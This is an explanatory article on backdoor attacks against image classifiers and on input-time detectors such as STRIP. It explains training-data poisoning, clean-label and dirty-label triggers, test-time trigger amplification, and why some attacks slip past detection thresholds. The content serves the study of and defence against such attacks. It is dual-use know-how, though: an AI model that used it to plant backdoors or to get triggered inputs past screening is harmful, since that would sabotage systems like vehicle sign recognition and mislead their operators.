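# Input-time backdoor detectors: how STRIP and frequency screening work, and why clean-label attacks often pass them

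## Backdoors, triggers and screening at test time

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Some defences leave the model unchanged and check each input as it arrives, rejecting those that seem to contain a trigger. Researchers often call such a detector a firewall. Most firewalls for image models use one of two methods. Some test whether a prediction stays unusually stable when the defender disturbs the input or the model. Others look for traces of the trigger in the image's frequency content, which is the mix of gradual and rapid changes in brightness across the image.

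A common claim is that STRIP and frequency screening miss clean-label attacks, in which every training example the attacker alters keeps its correct label, but do better against dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker also changes the labels. This seems odd because these detectors don't use training labels. Judging the claim requires knowing how a backdoor gets into a model and what is available to the detector's operator.

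### How training plants a backdoor

A classifier that reads traffic signs from a car's camera is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each class ("stop", "speed limit", "warning") and predicts the class with the highest probability. To train it, an engineer collects correctly labeled images and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels across the whole training set. The engineer then checks the classifier's accuracy on images held back from training.

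Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. Suppose an attacker copies some photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow sticker onto each copy and labels the copies "speed limit". The copies are poisoned examples, and "speed limit" is the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss as a sum of two terms, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones. Minimizing the clean term trains the network to classify plain stop signs as "stop", while minimizing the poisoned term trains it to classify stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit". A large network can reduce both terms by giving the sticker more weight than the rest of the sign.

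Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested this attack on a sign-recognition network, using a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The network trained with the bomb trigger had a larger drop on clean images of speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, but an owner with no clean network for comparison would have little reason to notice.

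The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the last convolutional layer (the final layer that picks out visual features), they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

Planting a backdoor can take very few poisoned examples. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, put a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabelled them all as sevens. The trained model then classified 99.86% of digits bearing the square as sevens. In a face-recognition attack that Guo and colleagues describe, about one poisoned example in 10,000 was enough for a success rate above 90%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns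 to the target class. It excludes inputs that already belong to the target class because the model would probably assign them to it anyway.

Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no further access to it. She can put the sticker on a stop sign and wait for a car or, if the model takes uploaded files, edit the trigger into an image and submit it. The owner's accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the held-back images contain no stickers. In a separate experiment on digits, Gu and colleagues found that backdoored networks had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a network without a backdoor.

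### What a firewall's owner has to work with

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences against backdoors into five groups. People who control the training can filter poisoned examples out of the data, or change the training process so that the backdoor does not take hold. People who receive a finished model can inspect it for signs of a backdoor, or try to repair it, for instance by retraining it or pruning neurons. The fifth option is a firewall, which screens inputs to the model and blocks those it flags as malicious. The other four usually require training or fine-tuning a model, which many users of third-party models lack the resources to do. A firewall has drawbacks during use instead, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names two of them, delay on each input and clean inputs wrongly flagged. A firewall also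 leaves the backdoor in place, so any triggered input that gets past it works as well as before. *SCALE-UP* (2023), a paper on one such detector, points out that a firewall can also help companies that offer a model as an online service trace malicious inputs back to their origin.

The usual threat model, the set of assumptions about what each side can do, assumes a powerful attacker. Gao and colleagues assume she has full access to the training data and the model, and can choose the trigger's pattern, size and position. The firewall's owner has the deployed model and a modest collection of clean samples. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes 1,000 of these by default, drawn from the same distribution as the clean training data. The owner cannot change the model and has no access to the poisoned training set. Her access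 to the model's internals varies. Some firewalls need only the model's predictions, while others use its parameters or the activity of its internal layers.

Above all, the owner of the traffic-sign classifier has no triggered inputs. An attacker has no reason to provide any, and she cannot guess what they look like. She has a thousand ordinary photographs of signs and no particular reason to check for yellow squares. She also does not know whether her model has a backdoor. If it has none, every alarm the firewall raises is false.

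### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most firewalls compute a score s(x) for each input x, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and reject the input if s(x) is at least some threshold τ. They differ mainly in how they compute the score. STRIP, for example, blends the input with other images and measures how random the resulting predictions are. Low randomness is suspicious, so STRIP reverses the comparison and rejects inputs whose randomness is below the threshold.

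The owner has no triggered inputs, so she has to set τ from clean ones. She scores her clean samples, decides what share of clean traffic she is willing to reject, and sets τ so that this share of the clean scores is at or above it. With 1,000 photographs and a tolerance of 1%, τ is the tenth-highest score. Gao and colleagues instead fit a normal distribution to the clean scores and take the percentile from the fitted curve.

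Three rates describe how well the rule works.

| Rate | What it measures | Other names | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Share of clean inputs that the firewall rejects | False positive rate | 1 − true negative rate |
| False acceptance rate | Share of triggered inputs that the firewall accepts | False negative rate | 1 − detection rate |
| Detection rate | Share of triggered inputs that the firewall rejects | True positive rate, power | 1 − false acceptance rate |

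The false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other, but both depend on the threshold. In the digit experiment of Gao and colleagues, a false rejection rate of 3% came with a false acceptance rate of 0.75%. Lowering the false rejection rate to 2% and then 1% raised the false acceptance rate to 1.1% and then 1.85%, so the detection rate fell from 99.25% to 98.15%.

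Researchers can measure false acceptance because they make their own triggered inputs, but the firewall's owner cannot. This makes possible a mistake that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns about in security research generally. If researchers tune a threshold on the same data they use for the final test, the results look better than anything a user could reproduce. A fair test of a firewall fixes τ from clean samples before counting the triggered inputs that get through.

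Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold τ varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, triggered inputs tend to look less suspicious than clean ones.

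Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a given false rejection rate. A detector that scores every triggered input above 96% of clean inputs and below the other 4% has an AUROC of 0.96, but at a false rejection rate of 1% it catches nothing, because the threshold is above all the triggered inputs' scores. A detector that scores 92% of triggered inputs above every clean input and cannot distinguish the remaining 8% from clean ones also has an AUROC of 0.96 (0.92 plus half of 0.08), but it catches about 92% at the same false rejection rate. If a paper reports only the AUROC, readers cannot tell which case its detector is closer to.

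### When triggered inputs are rare

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when triggered inputs are rare. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier processes 1,000,000 images, of which 100 carry the sticker, and that the firewall's false rejection rate and false acceptance rate are both 1%. It rejects 99 of the 100 triggered images and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

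The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of inputs that are triggered, then

share of alarms that are real = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false rejection rate).

With p at one in 10,000, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false rejection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one real alarm to the 99. For half the alarms to be real, the false rejection rate would have to fall from the example's 1% to about 0.01%.

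*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. It considers a site that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Arp and colleagues make a related point with an artificial dataset that has one attack for every hundred harmless cases. The receiver operating characteristic curve looks excellent even though most of the alarms are false.

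How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. A website that asks a user to upload a different photograph can probably tolerate rejecting one clean image in a hundred. This rate is a bigger problem for a car that discards one sign in a hundred, or for a company that wants a person to review each alarm. Acceptances are much more reliable, since only one of the 989,902 images the firewall lets through is triggered. But the attacker may need only one, and she decides when to send triggered inputs and how many, so the owner cannot treat p as a stable property of the traffic.

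### Which guarantees are possible

In general, a model's owner can be assured that the detector will reject few clean inputs, but not that it will accept few triggered ones. Xian and colleagues show why by treating screening as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the clean distribution. The alternative is only that it does not, because the defender does not know the distribution of triggered inputs.

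Their method for controlling false rejections borrows from conformal prediction, a set of techniques that use the ranking of scores on known data to make statements about new data. The owner picks the highest false rejection rate she will tolerate, α, and a small probability δ that an unlucky draw of clean samples breaks the guarantee. She then sets τ so that the share of her n clean scores at or below it is

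1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample. If future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, and the scores are independent and continuous, then with probability at least 1 − δ the false rejection rate is no higher than α. This holds for any such score, even if it detects triggers poorly.

The margin is large at realistic sample sizes. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.043. To guarantee that at most 5% of clean inputs are rejected, an owner must therefore set τ above all but about seven of her 1,000 clean scores, and she cannot guarantee a rate below 4.3%. At that rate, the firewall in the earlier example could reject about 43,000 clean images in a million. Guaranteeing 1% by this formula would take about 18,400 samples.

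The owner can calculate a tighter bound if she commits in advance to using her highest clean score as the threshold. The true false rejection rate then exceeds α only if all n samples fell in the lower 1 − α of the score distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 1,000 samples, this gives a bound of 0.3% with 95% confidence. About 30,000 samples would lower it to 0.01%, the rate at which half the alarms in the example would be real. However, the higher threshold lets more triggered inputs through. Neither calculation holds if the traffic changes, for example if a threshold set on summer photographs is used for signs covered in snow.

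No such bound exists for missed triggers because, as Xian and colleagues point out, nobody can prove anything about the detection rate without some assumption about the triggered inputs. A firewall with a 1% false rejection rate accepts a region of inputs that contains 99% of the clean ones. If the attacker's images stay inside that region after the trigger is added, the firewall accepts them, and collecting more clean samples does not help. If triggered and clean inputs have the same distribution of scores, the detection rate equals the false rejection rate.

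Their experiments show the same asymmetry. The score they recommend measures how far an input's representation inside the network lies from the average clean representation, allowing for the normal spread. They tested it against ten attacks on a dataset of German traffic signs. The false rejection rate stayed in line with the theoretical bound for all ten, but the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 across attacks.

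Assumptions about the trigger make guarantees possible, but so far only in narrow settings. Xian and colleagues analyse a case with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed pattern of known overall size. Only one pattern fits the backdoored model in this case, so the defender can recover the trigger from the model and work out the best possible test. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) provides a guarantee for a detector that inspects real image networks and never examines incoming inputs. The guarantee covers triggers that change the image only slightly and still work when random noise is added. For small random-pattern triggers, it covered 98% of the attacks on German traffic signs and 40% of those on TinyImageNet, a dataset with many more classes. Weaker or larger triggers can fall outside the guarantee.

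Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what a defender could achieve in principle at test time, given the full description of the model. In their game, the attacker starts from a yes-or-no function f and receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker must then produce a function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must determine which pair it is.

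With unlimited computing power, the defender can do well if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. The defender predicts the right answer for the suspect input from the function's behaviour on other inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and rejects the input if the majority vote contradicts the function's output. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no computationally efficient defence exists for the broad class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute.

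Even the favourable result depends on the trigger being drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if the attacker may choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor becomes too easy, because the defender cannot distinguish a function with a backdoor inserted from one with a backdoor removed. In practice attackers do choose their triggers, as Gu and colleagues chose the Post-it note, and they can choose them with a particular firewall in mind.

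## What clean-label and dirty-label mean

The yellow-sticker attack on the traffic-sign classifier is a dirty-label attack because every poisoned example is a stop sign with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack on the same classifier, the attacker would alter photographs of speed-limit signs without changing their labels.

"Clean-label" and "dirty-label" describe the poisoned examples in a training set. Each poisoned example is an image with true class c and a label y, and in both kinds of attack y is the target class t. The label is wrong in a dirty-label attack (c ≠ t) and correct in a clean-label attack (c = t).

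| | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned example (training) | True class: stop; label: speed limit | True class: speed limit; label: speed limit |
| Triggered input (test time) | True class: stop; prediction: speed limit | True class: stop; prediction: speed limit |

The bottom row is the same for both types of attack: the firewall receives an image from a class other than the target, with a trigger in it, and the model assigns it to the target class. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) illustrates the dirty-label case with an image of an aeroplane that the attacker has labelled "dog".

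Dirty-label and clean-label attacks differ in how the training images relate to the images submitted later. A dirty-label attacker trains the model on the same kind of image she will later submit, such as a stop sign with a sticker as the trigger. A clean-label attacker usually shows the model the sticker only on speed-limit signs, and relies on it to respond the same way when the sticker appears on something else.

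Researchers define the two terms slightly differently. Guo and colleagues classify attacks by who assigns the labels, which is the attacker in a "corrupted-label" attack and the legitimate trainer in a clean-label one. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) instead requires every poisoned example to look correctly labelled to a human. An attacker who trains the model herself could assign any label but keep the correct ones, so her attack could be clean-label by the second definition but not the first. Whether an image looks correctly labelled is also a matter of degree, and Turner and colleagues had to limit how much they altered their images because heavily altered ones no longer looked like their class.

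None of these definitions depends on what the trigger looks like. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of small opaque patch in a dirty-label attack, on relabelled images of other classes, and in a clean-label attack, on correctly labelled images of the target class. Dirty-label attackers can also use triggers too faint to see. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who compares images with labels can still notice these attacks, because the picture contradicts its label.

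### Why attackers keep the labels correct

Correct labels make the attacker's job harder because the model can learn to predict "speed limit" from the sign itself, with little reliance on the trigger. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) estimates that the attacker must alter about ten times the share of examples needed for a dirty-label attack.

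The main attraction of a clean-label attack is that someone who checks images against labels finds nothing wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that such a check can expose a dirty-label attack. They hid 100 dirty-label examples among 50,000 training images of animals and vehicles. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the training set by loss, which is high when an image fits its label poorly. The 300 highest-ranked images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled. A random selection of 300 would have included fewer than one on average. An inspector who finds a few trucks labelled as birds, all with the same mark in the corner, has probably found the attack.

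*Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) adds that wrong labels make the model rely heavily on the trigger, which can also expose the backdoor to automatic defences.

Some attackers also have no control over the labels. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who posts altered images online and waits for a company to collect them. The company labels the images itself, so the attacker must assume that the labels will be correct. Zeng and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that learns from photographs its users supply. A malicious user can alter pictures of her own face but has no access to anyone else's.

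A correct label does not hide a visible trigger, so most clean-label attackers also limit the trigger's amplitude, which is the largest change it makes to any pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Many papers treat changes of up to 16 as imperceptible. Souri and colleagues acknowledge evidence that people can still spot poisoned images, so they also tested smaller changes. Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 cut their attack's success rate from 85% to 37%.

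Clean labels are meant to hide an attack from people who see the training data. The firewall's owner does not see that data, so a wrong label would not have helped her detect the attack. If clean-label attacks are harder for her to catch, the cause must be in the trained model or in the triggers that clean-label attackers choose.

### Families of clean-label attack

Clean-label triggers have little in common except that the training examples that plant them are correctly labeled. For an input-time detector, the most important differences are how much of the image the trigger covers, how much it changes the pixels, and whether it works on inputs of any class. STRIP was designed to detect triggers that work on any class, which are called input-agnostic.

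The simplest method adds a pattern to ordinary images of the target class and changes nothing else. Barni and colleagues used this method in an attack that later papers call SIG. They overlaid handwritten digits with a faint gradient that brightens from one side to the other, and German traffic signs with faint wavy stripes. The attacker can start from any class, but when the target was one speed-limit sign, other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to misclassify. The main success rates for traffic signs average only the seven most vulnerable classes out of fifteen, so they overstate how well the trigger works across all classes.

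*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses reflections, like those a camera picks up through a window, as the trigger. Its attack, Refool, blends a second photograph into the original image. The second photograph comes from a set of 200 and varies in brightness and blur, so the trigger has no fixed pattern. Reflections also occur in ordinary photographs, so a firewall that rejected every image with a reflection would reject clean images too.

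In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues returned to a single fixed pattern. They asked which faint pattern would stand out most from natural images, measured by the shift it causes relative to the images' natural spread in the same direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, and under a simplified model of this tendency, they proved that the best pattern is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. The proof covers their measure of contrast but not what a network will learn, so they tested that separately. On a dataset of 50,000 small images, 20 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 96%, counting inputs from all nine other classes. A one-pixel checkerboard is also the fastest variation in brightness a pixel grid can hold, which makes it an obvious test for frequency screening.

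Turner and colleagues found that adding a small corner pattern to ordinary target-class images was mostly ineffective, so they also altered the images to make their natural features harder for a model to use. The trained models then depended on the pattern. They classified the poisoned images correctly with the pattern and generally misclassified them without it, though they were accurate on ordinary test images. The attacker adds only the corner pattern to the inputs she submits, so a firewall never receives images with the altered features.

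Two further attacks keep the trigger out of the training data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses poisoned images that look like the target class to a person, but whose internal representation in a neural network resembles that of triggered images from another class. A model that learns to put the poisoned images in the target class tends to put the triggered ones there too. The method was designed for a victim who adapts an existing network that the attacker also knows. Souri and colleagues extended the idea to networks trained from scratch. Their poisoned images change the model's parameters during training much as triggered images with the target label would.

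Both attacks work best when the attacker chooses a single source class. Zeng and colleagues classify both as unable to work from every class, but this slightly overstates the first attack's limits. In a test with 20 classes, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 69% of the time with a single source class and 31% of the time when the source could be any class except the target, compared with 5% for random guessing.

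Zeng and colleagues argued that earlier clean-label attacks were weak because their triggers were arbitrary and unrelated to the target class. Their attack, Narcissus, uses a pattern that makes a model more confident in the target class even when the image already belongs to it, so the trigger acts much like a natural feature of that class. They suggest that the trigger may activate similar neurons to genuine images of the class, which would make it hard to remove without harming the model's normal performance.

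| Attack | Extent of the trigger | Amplitude in training | Amplitude at test time | Works from every class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Whole image | 20 (signs) or 30 (digits) | 30 to 80 | Yes, but unevenly |
| Refool | Whole image, different each time | Sharp reflections at 5–40% of the second photograph's brightness | Same range | Yes |
| Checkerboard | Whole image | 10 or 16 | 10 to 24 | Yes |
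| Label-Consistent | 3×3 pixels in one or all four corners of a 32×32 image | 16 to 255 | Up to 255 | Yes |
| Hidden Trigger | 30×30 patch on a 224×224 image | No trigger; other changes up to 16 | 255 | Weakly; best from one chosen class |
| Sleeper Agent | Small patch | No trigger; other changes usually up to 16 | 255 | No, one chosen class |
| Narcissus | Whole image | 16 | 48 | Yes |

These are the main settings for each attack, but some attacks have variants. For example, Zeng and colleagues made a version of Narcissus for physical objects, in which the trigger is a small square patch.

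### Stronger triggers at test time

In most of these attacks, the trigger is fainter in training than at test time, or absent from training. Researchers call the increase in strength test-time amplification. Zeng and colleagues justify it on the grounds that people may examine training data at leisure, while test inputs often arrive online and need an immediate prediction, as in a self-driving car.

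Strengthening the trigger at test time can greatly increase an attack's success rate. Barni and colleagues added a gradient of amplitude 30 to 30% of the training images of the digit seven. At the same amplitude, the trigger made the model classify 49% of other digits as sevens. Raising the amplitude to 80 at test time, without changing the model, increased this to 87%. Turner and colleagues trained models with a corner pattern of amplitude 16. Wherever this faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible version succeeded almost always. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images with a checkerboard of amplitude 4. Their success rate rose from 37% at that amplitude to 96% when the test-time amplitude was 10.

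A model can thus learn a trigger from faint examples and respond more strongly to a bolder version that was absent from its training data. Trigger strength is how far the trigger outweighs the rest of the input inside the model, so it depends on what the model learned as well as on amplitude, the size of the change to the pixels. Even an opaque patch has little strength if the model did not learn to rely on it.

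A firewall inspects inputs at test time, which Zeng and colleagues assume nobody does, so it changes how an attacker weighs amplifying the trigger. Amplification makes the attack more likely to succeed, but it also leaves a larger trace in the pixels and may make the prediction suspiciously stable. An attacker who expects a firewall might choose a fainter trigger and accept a lower success rate. A detection rate measured at one amplitude is therefore weak evidence of how often the same attack would be caught at another, and a fair comparison between attacks has to state the amplitude used at test time. Amplification is also less practical in physical attacks. Zeng and colleagues left it out of theirs because nobody can control the exact pixel values that a camera records.

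### Hard cases for the definition

The hidden-trigger attacks show why the definition should not require poisoned examples to contain the trigger. Guo and colleagues' formal account includes this requirement and, read literally, would exclude the attack by Saha and colleagues. Under a definition based on true class and label, that attack is clean-label because the poisoned images belong to the target class and keep their correct label.

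Souri and colleagues also tested a variant in which they altered images from every class and left all the labels correct. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was 42%, compared with 85% when all the poisoned examples came from the target class. Poisoning 3% raised the variant's rate to 67%. Many of the poisoned examples have c ≠ t and y = c, so the attack is neither dirty-label nor clean-label in the strict sense, but it meets Turner and colleagues' requirement that every label look right. Since the claim about firewalls concerns correct labels, it makes most sense to group this variant with the clean-label attacks.

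Amplifying the trigger at test time doesn't change whether an attack is clean-label, because that depends only on the training set, which is finished before the attacker submits her first input. Two clean-label attacks with identical training sets can still send very different inputs to a firewall.

A wrong label alone does not make an image part of a dirty-label attack, and a mislabelled image with no trigger is usually just a mistake. If a worker labels a plain stop sign "speed limit", the error may make the model slightly less accurate, but it does not teach the model to respond to a hidden pattern. Most of the 300 suspicious images that Turner and colleagues inspected were not poisoned, so an inspector needs more than a poor match between image and label to conclude that someone has planted a backdoor.

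The attacker does not always have to edit the image. Suppose some stop signs in the training photographs already have yellow stickers, and she relabels only those as "speed limit". The sticker now predicts the wrong label and can serve as a trigger. This is a dirty-label attack because the relabeled photographs come from another class but carry the target label.

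## STRIP: measuring how random the predictions become

A firewall's owner cannot guess what a trigger looks like, but she can look for an effect that many triggers share. A sticker that makes a model classify stop signs, warning signs and parking signs all as "speed limit" has to outweigh everything else in the picture. If she mixes a second photograph into the image, the sticker will probably outweigh that too, and the model will still predict "speed limit". An ordinary photograph of a stop sign contains nothing so dominant, so mixing in a second photograph usually makes the model's prediction uncertain.

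STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", turns this idea into a score. Gao and colleagues published it in 2019. Liu, Li and colleagues call it the first detector of triggered inputs that needs only a model's outputs (*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, 2023). The stability tests, also called perturbation tests, began with STRIP.

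### The algorithm

The owner keeps a set of clean images for the firewall to draw on. When an input x arrives, STRIP does the following:

1. Draw N images at random from the clean set.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of x by adding the two images pixel by pixel, with fixed weights.
3. Run the model on each of the N blends and record the probability it gives to every class.
4. Calculate the Shannon entropy of each set of probabilities.
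5. Average the N entropies to get a single score, H(x).
6. Reject x if H(x) is at or below the threshold.

The model also classifies the original, unblended x, and the system uses that prediction if STRIP accepts the input.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. If the model gives probability yᵢ to class i for blend n, the entropy of that blend is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

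and the score of the input is

H(x) = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ.

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. The maximum is log₂ of the number of classes, which is 3.32 bits for 10 classes and 5.43 bits for 43 classes.

Suppose the traffic-sign model has only three classes, "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", so the maximum is 1.585 bits. The firewall blends a clean stop sign with a photograph of a warning sign. Both signs are now faintly visible, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.2 for "speed limit". The entropy is

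−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits.

The firewall then blends the same warning sign with a stop sign that carries the yellow sticker. The sticker still dominates, and the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each. The entropy is

−(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.029 + 0.066 + 0.066 = 0.161 bits.

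One blend is not enough because a clean sign sometimes stays easy to recognise after blending. If two more blends of the clean stop sign had entropies of 1.30 and 0.57 bits, the average over all three would be 1.12 bits, still far above the triggered sign's.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a handwritten 8. They blended the clean digit separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied considerably. When the same 8 had a small square in the corner, the model predicted 7, the target class, for every blend. They also took single images of a 7, a 0 and a 3 and blended each with 1,000 other digits. With the square present, the model predicted 7 for all the blends.

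The STRIP paper explains the method in terms of how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend, but the formula measures how spread out the model's class probabilities are for each blend separately. If the model gave all its probability to 5 for one blend and to 3 for the next, both would score zero bits, and STRIP would reject the input even though the predictions changed. Varying predictions usually come with spread-out probabilities, because a blend of two clean images contains evidence for two classes. But a clean image of a sign will cause a false alarm if the sign is large and sharp enough for the model to classify it with high confidence in every blend.

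STRIP needs the model's probabilities, so it does not work with a service that returns only the predicted class. It needs neither the model's parameters nor labels for the clean images.

### Setting the threshold

STRIP's threshold comes from the scores of clean inputs. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to these scores, and in such a distribution 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, their clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. The threshold for a 1% false rejection rate is therefore about

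0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27 bits.

They report 0.28, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the mean and standard deviation.

The threshold applies only to the model it was calculated for. Mean clean scores in the STRIP experiments ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits, so using the CIFAR-10 model's threshold of 0.28 on a digit classifier would reject most clean digits. An owner who replaces her model has to measure the clean scores again.

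The normal distribution is a poor approximation at very low false rejection rates, because it extends below zero and entropy cannot be negative. For one of the digit models, a false rejection rate of 0.05% would put the threshold at about −0.05 bits, so STRIP would never reject anything. An owner can avoid this by taking the percentile directly from her clean scores, but she needs enough of them to estimate such a low rate.

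Other implementations use a different rule, which affects their detection rates. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, the STRIP module in a public library of backdoor attacks and defences, records the smallest and largest clean entropies and flags inputs outside that range. This rejects very few clean inputs but can miss more triggered ones. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the smallest clean entropy was 0.065 bits, while the threshold for a 0.5% false rejection rate was 0.225 bits. BackdoorBench's rule would accept any triggered input that scored between these two values.

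### The original tests

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They used dirty-label attacks, and each trigger succeeded on at least 99.86% of inputs. For each combination of dataset and trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with N = 100. The table gives the clean scores in bits and the results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

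| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square of nine pixels | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | The same small pattern | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

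In four of the five cases, STRIP accepted no triggered inputs. With zero misses in 2,000 triggered inputs, the actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, however, the clean and triggered scores were far apart. With the small pattern, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001 bits.

The paper says that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%. In its own results, however, the false acceptance rate for the MNIST square was 1.85%, so 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits got through. The abstract makes the weaker claim that the overall rate is below 1%, which is consistent with the table's average of 0.37% over the five cases.

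MNIST is harder because the digit model still assigns a fairly high probability to one class when two clean digits are overlaid. The mean clean score is only about 0.2 bits out of a possible 3.32, so the threshold has to be close to zero. A triggered digit can then pass even if its predictions are only slightly random. If the model assigns an average of 99.7% probability to the target class and the remaining 0.3% to one other class, the score is about 0.03 bits, just above the threshold. With the heart trigger, halving the false rejection rate to 0.5% lowered the threshold to 0.0057 bits and raised the false acceptance rate from zero to 1.5%.

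A less accurate network also made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network with about 70% accuracy had a false acceptance rate of 0.6% at a false rejection rate of 1%, while the deeper network in the table had no false acceptances. Gao and colleagues examined the triggered images that STRIP had accepted and found that most had failed as attacks, because the model no longer assigned them to the target class. The false acceptance rate counts these harmless images as misses. The share of triggered inputs that both get past the detector and fool the model matters more to an owner, and a detection rate alone does not measure it.

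### Faint, large and multiple triggers

A trigger that is hard to see can still be easy for STRIP to detect. Gao and colleagues made the small CIFAR-10 pattern between 50% and 90% transparent and trained a separate model on each version. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP caught every triggered input up to 80% transparency and missed 0.1% of them at 90%. A pattern that is 90% transparent changes each pixel by at most about 25 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which is not far above the limit of 16 that many clean-label attackers use. Despite this low amplitude, the trigger strength was high, with an attack success rate of 99.93%, because the model had learned from relabelled images to rely on the faint pattern.

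The scores do suggest that the 90% version was closer to its limit. The highest score of any triggered input rose from 0.017 bits at 80% transparency to 0.62 at 90%. At least one image with the faintest pattern therefore produced quite uncertain predictions after blending, though nearly all such images still scored below the threshold.

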